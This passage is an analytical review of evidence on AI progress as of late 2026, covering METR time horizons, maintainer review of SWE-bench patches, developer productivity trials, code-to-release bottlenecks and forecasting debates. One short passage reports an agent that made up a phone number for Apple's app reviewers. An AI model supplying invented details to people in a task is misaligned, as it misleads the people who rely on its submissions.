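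The faster pace also seems to have lasted. The LessWrong post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of developers' computing power and could no longer grow so quickly. METR's June test of Mythos 5 was consistent with progress staying roughly on trend. Faisal gives the doubling time in METR's November update as about 3.6 months, again about tenfold growth a year. Together, these results make it likely that horizons on checkable software tasks have grown faster since 2024 than before, though how much faster is uncertain. They are much weaker evidence of a further acceleration during 2026.

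Tests on other material offer only limited support for a steady pace. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies the method to a machine learning benchmark and finds that a single exponential curve fits the results from June 2023 to February 2026 remarkably well, but the data begin too late to show whether growth was slower before. The human times are also estimates by language models, with no real measurements to check them against. The MIT data fit a steady trend too, but they cover only about a year and a half.

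A separate claim of acceleration concerns one developer, Anthropic. In a study published in November 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the gain, but has no decisive evidence.

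Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also uses an index of benchmark scores, so "1.9 times as fast" means the index gained points 1.9 times as quickly. The index does not measure how much more work the models can do for each extra point.

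## Do gains on tests appear in real work?

Software offers the best evidence on whether higher test scores lead to more finished work, because programmers' tools record almost every step. A programmer saves changes in small batches called commits, then opens a pull request to ask a colleague to review the changes and merge them into the project. Someone later packages the merged code into a release that people can install. Counts at each stage show that AI has greatly increased the amount of code people write but increased the number of finished products much less.

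### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of coding agents, contains 500 real bug fixes from 12 popular Python projects. Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of simple fixes in well-known code. An agent's patch counts as working if it passes automated tests.

A project may still reject a patch that passes the tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers, who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

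The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treats 68% as the highest rate any author could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their automated test scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

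The maintainers rejected some patches mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other parts of the code, and some because they did not properly fix the bug even though they passed the tests. Newer models tended to fail in less serious ways. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'.

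The result is best read as a measure of how much work remained after a 2025 model had passed the tests, and newer models probably leave less. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, and many of the style problems would be quick to fix. The maintainers also overlooked missing tests, which helped the models, but they may have recognised some of the human patches.

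Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers write tests to check a specific change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 bugs, and they found valid patches for only one bug. On this benchmark, then, the tests were much more often too lenient than too strict.

### METR's trials with and without AI

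In early 2025, AI made some experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

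Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The models also lacked much of the developers' knowledge of their projects, which averaged over a million lines of code. The slowdown result is now out of date, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

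METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task times by 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The true effect could be anywhere from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

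The bigger problem was that developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part in METR's study because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

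Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference on six of them and halves the time on the other four, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, or by 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no gain.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, puts the speedup at about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. Some developers also worked on other things while an agent ran, so the time spent on any one task is hard to define. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR says newer models seem to speed developers up materially, but this kind of trial is no longer reliable.

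### A company that doubled its pull requests

Company records avoid part of this problem because they include the tasks that developers would have kept out of a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a business software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

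AI may not have caused all of that increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and by April 2026 it was about 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once, so it could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. So AI probably multiplied output by 1.5 to 2.1 in total.

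The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so people do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, even though they had an incentive to. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise either. This is mildly reassuring, although it would not reveal bugs that nobody had noticed or code that had become harder to maintain. People were also looking at the code less closely:

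| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company kept up largely by having software do more of the reviewing.

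He and his colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The weaker result in older repositories fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers on large, mature projects.

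### From code to releases and downloads

More pull requests do not necessarily mean more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. The gains got smaller at almost every step towards a finished product:

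| Increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete (2022) | Agents working alongside the developer (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The study's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are sums of separate estimates for successive generations of tools, and no single group of developers showed the full 180% increase in commits. The commits figure also includes work by agents that run without supervision.

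People often adopt a new tool when they start a big project, so busy periods might explain some of the increase. To check, the researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found that commits rose 23%, much less than with AI tools. Tools without AI also had much smaller effects at every other stage, including releases, so busy periods probably explain little of the gain. The size of the gain in releases is less certain because those figures cover far fewer developers.

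Developers added 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and were adding about 100,000 a month by April 2026. But the number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, did not rise. New apps on Google Play and new extensions in the Chrome Web Store did not attract more total downloads either.

These results are compatible with the doubling at the company that He and colleagues studied. Pull requests are an intermediate step, and Demirer and colleagues also found a large increase at that step. He and colleagues did not measure how many finished features reached customers or how much customers valued them.

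### Why the gains shrink

Four explanations make different predictions about where the gains should disappear.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Human review and coordination are a bottleneck | Gains shrink at each stage that needs people, and reviewers get more work |
| Workflows change slowly | Gains grow with experience even if the models stay the same |
| Demand is limited | More products appear, but total use does not rise |
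| Tests and output counts measure the wrong thing | Much of the extra work is unusable or unimportant |

AI's gains are smaller for releasing code than for writing it, and the best explanation is a bottleneck in the other work a release needs. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, with 40 spent writing code and 60 spent planning, reviewing and testing. If AI makes the writing ten times as fast, the release still takes 64 hours, so the team can release only 56% more often. Even instant writing would allow only 67% more releases. Models that fail unpredictably make the bottleneck worse, because someone has to check everything they produce.

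Both output studies support this explanation. In He's study, reviewers' workload doubled, and pull requests that the company attributed to AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Demirer and colleagues estimated how easily extra code can replace human effort at the next stage, and got 0.25, a low value on a scale that starts at 0 (not at all). This estimate, derived from the autocomplete results, underpredicted the commits and pull requests of developers who used agents. They think this is because agents also help with later stages, so the bottleneck may be moving closer to the finished product.

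However, a completely rigid bottleneck would be hard to square with data from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that if coding took half of their time and each piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code. Either the other work is more flexible than that, or much of the extra code is less useful than the old code. Kwa uses a standard economic formula in which total output is:

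(code output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If β is one half and other output is unchanged, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5, to allow for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. If AI's code is also nearly twice as long as a person's for the same function, the eightfold rise in code only about doubles total output. These are Kwa's estimates, and some colleagues disagree with them.

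The evidence that slow-changing workflows limit the gains is mixed. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that Demirer attributes the limit to ways of working that predate AI, and suggests smaller teams with more people assigned to merging and releasing. If developers mainly needed practice, their gains should grow even when the model stays the same. But the first developers to adopt autocomplete in 2022 saw no growth after an initial spike while the model was unchanged. Among early users of Claude Code, the gain fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Opus 4.5. That rise looks more like the effect of a better model than of practice.

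He and colleagues did find larger gains among developers who had used AI more, though this may be because productive developers use it more. They found no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out, but by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, too few for a good comparison. Reorganising a company could take much longer than learning a tool, and some observers expect it to take decades.

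Limited demand could explain why downloads have not kept up with releases, since people have only so much time for apps and new ones are hard to find. The new apps may also be worse. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, but either explanation could account for this. Limited demand is a less convincing explanation for why releases have not kept up with code, because users cannot reject an app before its release, although developers may abandon projects they expect nobody to want.

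There is good evidence that tests and output counts can mislead. METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests, and lines of code are an even worse measure, since models can be wordy. A subtler problem is that people use AI to do things that were not previously worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small project. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the wording of the question.

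Even those figures may be too high. METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know the history of such estimates, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that seven of its staff completed AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast in January 2026, but METR believes their productivity rose by substantially less.

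Each explanation therefore seems to matter most at a different stage. Incomplete tests explain much of the gap between benchmark scores and acceptable code, and human bottlenecks explain much of the gap between code and releases. Weak demand, poor quality or both explain why new apps have attracted so few extra users.

### Work outside software

There is less evidence from other fields, and most of it is older. Demirer et al. cite a review which found that AI usually raises productivity on a task by 15% to 50%, in studies that include customer support, law, consulting and writing. Most of those studies tested early chatbots and autocomplete tools. One of them, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers customer support, one of the most routine kinds of office work. He et al. cite it as evidence that less experienced workers gain the most.

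If the bottleneck explanation is right, more of the gain should appear in customer support than in software development, because a support worker's reply goes straight to the customer, while code must still be merged and released. Reviewing documents for a lawsuit is probably more like software development, because a lawyer still has to decide what to do with the findings.

Book publishing looks rather like the app stores. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Unlike the new apps, the extra books benefited readers somewhat, because many niche titles each appealed to a few people.

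Time savings across whole companies look much smaller than savings on single tasks. Fisher (2025), writing for the trade site Reworked, reports that a National Bureau of Economic Research survey found an average saving of 2.8%, or about 13 minutes in an eight-hour day. Anders Humlum, an economist quoted in the article, was surprised that AI had not yet changed people's earnings or hours, given how quickly they had adopted it. However, time saved is only a rough guide to output, and the figure predates the agents of 2026.

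## What are the cases that progress is overstated, underrated or steady?

AI test scores have risen much faster than the amount of finished work companies get from AI, and observers disagree about which is the better guide to progress. The two best-known positions both appeared in April 2025. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, describes a scenario in which, by the end of 2027, AI automates AI research and then greatly surpasses people. A more moderate view is that progress is broad and steady, without AI suddenly taking over whole fields.

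### The case that progress is overstated

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's essay at length. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People judge AI progress mainly by benchmarks, which need precise tasks with answers that are easy to check.
2. Professional work depends heavily on context and judgment, which such tasks leave out.
3. High scores are therefore weak evidence that a model can do professional work.
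4. Even a capable model has little economic effect until companies build products with it and reorganise their work, which took decades with earlier technologies.

They conclude that people overestimate both what current models can do and how soon AI will transform the economy.

Much of this argument is about construct validity, or how well a test measures what people take it to measure. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, which language models do well, and hardly tests the rest of a lawyer's work. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) adds that any task precise enough for a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train on. If so, scores will rise fastest on the tasks least like ordinary work.

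The argument that adoption is slow relies on past cases. AlphaZero, a chess program, surpassed every human player after three hours of playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to learn from real roads. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a health software company, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That figure is too old to show how much people use AI at work today.

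In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives another reason to distrust scores. Someone who is good at one kind of problem is usually good at similar ones, so an exam can test a small sample of a person's skills and still be informative. Models' abilities are much less connected, so a model with a high score may not do as well even on a slightly different version of the same question. Exams for people are also designed for candidates who have not memorised thousands of books. And jobs are more than collections of separate tasks, because workers have to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when something changes.

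One of Mitchell's examples is a word problem in which a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of the kiwis are rather small. Their size doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested do substantially worse. This weakness has probably faded, since Gemini 4 Carbon was almost fully consistent on maths in the November 2026 study of easy questions. But the same study found persistent trouble with pictures, so Mitchell's general point about uneven ability holds up better than her example.

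Scores have also risen fast on tests designed to be realistic, which is the main difficulty for the argument. The top score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, rose more than sixfold in less than a year. Kapoor and colleagues went further and asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store, which meant publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which needed a person to step in. It lost track of where the right login details were, and it made up a phone number for the reviewers. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app and most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it.

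One simple app is limited evidence, and agents still fail most of the freelance projects. But the rise shows that models are improving at more than exam questions.

It has less bearing on how soon AI will transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly, so they think neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. Fast adoption would be better evidence against it. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a forecast by some of the *AI 2027* team. But revenue measures what customers spend on AI, and the software studies suggest that finished work grows more slowly.

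### The case that progress is underrated

The *AI 2027* authors are most interested in whether AI can automate AI research. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Some benchmarks closely resemble the work of AI developers.
2. Models are improving quickly on those benchmarks, and already help programmers at the leading companies work faster.
3. Faster research produces better models, which speed up research again.

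The AI 2027 team concludes that AI may automate its own development within years, and that anyone who judges it by its current failures will be caught unprepared. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a joint statement with Narayanan and Kapoor, the team lists RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of machine learning and software tasks from METR, among the benchmarks it considers important.

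Their August 2026 forecast relies less on benchmarks than before, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation of coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times as fast programmers at AI companies work with AI as without it. If u is the uplift, the simplest version of the forecast assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that u is now 2, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that u will be 20 when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI. The time remaining is then:

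5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives about May 2028. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, from METR's trial of programmers, as roughly the lowest plausible value today. With that value, the same formula gives about 44 months, or spring 2030. Even a very poor estimate of the current uplift therefore moves the date by only two years.

The result depends more on whether uplift keeps doubling. Evidence for this includes surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The forecasters accept that the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that uplift would still be growing rapidly if the exaggeration stayed constant. This is reasonable, though the exaggeration may have grown as people became more enthusiastic about the models. METR's first trial found that programmers can think AI is speeding them up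 when it is slowing them down.

Another argument is that reports of AI failures go out of date within months. GPT-4o scored close to zero on Mercor's simplified accounting tasks, and about two years later Claude Opus 5 got them all right. An accountant who found GPT-4o useless and never tried a newer model would badly underestimate what models can do now.

Poor test conditions can also hide ability. *Position* (2026), a paper about coding benchmarks, reports that the scaffold, the environment and the information given to an agent can each change its score about as much as a new model generation does. Kapoor and colleagues point out that an agent may fail a web task only because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Low budgets can have the same effect. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a C compiler, a program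 that turns code into instructions a computer can run, and no benchmark with hundreds of tasks could spend that much on each one. METR notes that the agents whose code maintainers rejected might also have done better with feedback.

The strongest objection is that researchers choose tasks they can measure, and progress on those may not extend to the rest of people's work. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work* compares agent benchmarks with the activities that make up American jobs. GDPval had the best coverage, at 47.8% of activities, and all the benchmarks together covered 56.5%. Together they also covered 85.4% of the study's 41 skill categories. If skills transfer well, models may also be good at many of the untested activities, but we can't confirm that from these benchmarks.

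AI research itself includes work that is hard to measure. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (AI as Normal Technology, August 2026), a team including Narayanan and Kapoor gave frontier agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both. The agents had proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after quick tests on poor or artificial data. When an AI reviewer criticised their work, they added caveats instead of changing course. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model-use budget unspent.

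Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. The team also acknowledges that its leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself, and says it recruited collaborators with other views.

Models do much better when the result of an experiment is easy to score. In *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert. These findings are compatible because choosing the next experiment towards a fixed target is different from deciding which questions deserve months of work. Together they suggest that AI will speed up the measurable parts of AI research well before it can do all of it. The overall speedup depends on how much of the work is measurable, which nobody has established.

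### The case for steady progress

Someone who thinks progress is steady might argue:

1. Averaged over many tasks, models improve by a similar amount each year.
2. The improvement is spread over many kinds of work instead of completing one field at a time.
3. When AI takes over a task, people move to the parts of the job that it does less well.

Whole occupations should therefore change gradually, with enough warning for people to adapt.

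The MIT study of ordinary text-based work and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, both support the claim of broad improvement. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the index's current growth at about 15 points a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold much of this view. In *At a glance*, a guide to their essays, they summarise one essay's argument that no threshold of ability will lead to sudden effects. In June 2026 they applied this argument to programmers in *AI as Normal Technology*, describing knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI speeds up the middle layer, but people still have to decide what to build and take responsibility for delivering it. They think the evidence from software is already enough to reject the claim that AI will cause mass layoffs once it reaches a certain level of ability.

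Even the *AI 2027* team accepts part of the case. In the joint statement, they agree that people who lose a task to AI will probably be able to switch to another, until AI can do virtually everything as well as the best people. They also expect progress to be continuous, but to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research.

However, steady improvement can have abrupt effects when a model becomes good enough to use. Suppose an occupation has 100 tasks, employers give a task to AI once it can do that task successfully 90% of the time, and the success rate on every task rises by nine percentage points a year. If current success rates are spread evenly between 40.5% and 90%, employers hand over about 18 tasks a year for five and a half years. If the rates all lie between 81% and 90%, employers hand over all 100 tasks within a year. The average success rate rises at the same steady pace in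 both cases.

The App Store experiment shows how such a threshold might matter. An agent that almost publishes an app has no effect on Apple, but once it succeeds, someone can run thousands of copies. For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple a month before they published. Revenue is another example, since the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch index.

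Real occupations probably look more like the spread-out version of the example, because models' abilities are so uneven and some tasks need far higher reliability than others. A whole occupation is therefore unlikely to disappear suddenly in the near term. This offers less reassurance to people who spend most of their time on one task, such as transcribing recordings.

### What both sides expected, and what has happened

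The joint statement grew out of a workshop in July 2025, where participants tried to find strong disagreements about the next few years and failed. Carlini wrote the first draft, and both essays' authors revised it until they all agreed with it. In its forecasts, "strong AGI" means systems that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, in virtually everything people do.

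| Shared expectation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI could saturate the main benchmarks of 2025 by 2027 or 2028 | Broadly on course |
| AI may still fail at simple everyday tasks at the end of 2029 | Consistent so far |
| People will probably still do most jobs in early 2029 | Consistent so far |
| AI will probably not discover new science independently by early 2029 | Already doubtful in mathematics |

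In April 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that models had saturated many prominent benchmarks in the previous two years, and that many of the replacements were close to saturation too. By saturation, they meant that AI would match or beat human experts on all of a benchmark's tasks, under its own marking rules. But a test can stop being useful before any model gets a perfect score, because even a perfect programmer would fail a broken task that rejects correct work. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified because of its flaws and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too.

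One forecast used booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website as an example of an everyday task. A travel agent might choose an inconvenient time but would not send the customer to London, whereas the forecast said an AI might still sometimes fail that badly in 2029. It also gave filing taxes as an example. In late 2026, the best model passed only about 11% of the time on Surge AI's demanding tax assignments, and the strongest models still made occasional mistakes on questions that most people find easy. These results fit the forecast, but it said only that such failures would not be very surprising, so success would not have proved it wrong either.

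They seem to have been too pessimistic about science. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model settled the problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, by finding a counterexample in December. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and computer proof checkers verified a formal version.

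The forecast has probably already failed if independent discovery means finding an important new result without a person supplying the main idea. But if it means running a research programme from the choice of question to the final paper, the rejected AI research papers suggest that agents could not yet do this in the summer. Mathematics also suits AI unusually well because a program can check a proof, whereas a new drug needs months or years of trials.

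Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland about how far benchmark scores overstate AI's usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The other three accept that the gap between scores and usefulness is important, but think it is much smaller. When the joint statement appeared, their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides expect AI to saturate more benchmarks, so that result cannot settle the dispute.

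### How forecasters did on earlier benchmarks

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, including superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events, and experts in fields such as AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that occurred.

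| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. This supports the view that informed people underrate progress, at least on benchmarks. But the four forecasting errors are closely related, since a general improvement in language models would raise all four results. The forecasts also all predate GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every number in the table, because they expect scores to rise but doubt what benchmarks measure.

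The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and weapons. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the rule. So extending a trend is a respectable way to forecast a benchmark, which gives some support to people who expect steady progress. However, many of the questions concerned things that change slowly, and the rule cannot anticipate a change in the trend.

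Forecasters have also overestimated progress on AI benchmarks, so their errors don't always run in the same direction. In a separate survey, forecasters expected the top score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of 2025, but it was 81%. The reports of faulty tasks may explain part of the shortfall. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

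### The two sides' own predictions

*AI 2027* made many specific predictions, so outsiders can check them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), written by the scenario's own team, concluded that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. One of the largest misses was SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the top score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion, while the speedup to AI research was well behind.

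By August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measures included. It also counted some clear misses, including that China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort and that a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI had hardly changed. The team is grading its own forecast and chooses how to weight the measures, but a forecast whose events arrive somewhat late is much closer to the truth than one that expected little change.

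Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* shows a similar pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects were mostly wrong even in direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the technology is easier to predict than its consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor make fewer testable predictions, partly because they think the future depends heavily on human choices. They do predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. They argue that chance limits how accurate anyone can be, and that good human forecasters are already close to that limit.

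Results from ForecastBench challenge that prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human results come from a single exercise in 2024, so the models are being compared with old human forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is fair.

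A live contest avoids the problem. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points a year earlier. The prediction still stands, because the AI systems have drawn level with people without clearly passing them. If the systems soon level off, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about the limit, but a clear lead for AI in the next year or two would count against them.

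Some bold predictions have failed. Mitchell recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and said hospitals should stop training them. Ten years later, there is a shortage of radiologists. In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said models might be 6 to 12 months from doing everything software engineers do. With a month left in that range, this looks very unlikely, given how much planning and reviewing programmers still do.

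### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The best-known result, from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), concerns a demanding milestone. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each. It could cost no more than five times as much as a person, and its performance would be compared with that of people in 2025.

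The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

News reports can easily misstate these dates by leaving out the assumption that the milestone will be reached at all. An 80% chance that it is ever reached, multiplied by a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does, gives about a 40% chance by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance would have to be 62.5%, which happens in the late 2050s if it rises evenly between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is approximate because the published figures are medians of different people's answers.

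Even if this milestone is far off, models could already do expert-level work on routine, well-bounded tasks. A model could match typical accountants on most of their paperwork and still miss the milestone because it advised clients less well than the best tenth of accountants, or because it was poor at one other occupation. The panel's answer is therefore weak evidence that current test scores are overstated.

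The panel's shorter-term forecasts already look too cautious. In April and May 2026, it forecast the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time, as measured by METR. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. The median expert did not expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster until 2028.

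METR's November update put the best models' 50% horizon at about a work week. If their 80% horizon is about a tenth of that, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it is already about four hours. At the recent pace, it would double to eight hours in the first half of 2027. The estimate is rough because METR has since changed its tasks, but the trend would have to slow a great deal for the experts' date to be right.

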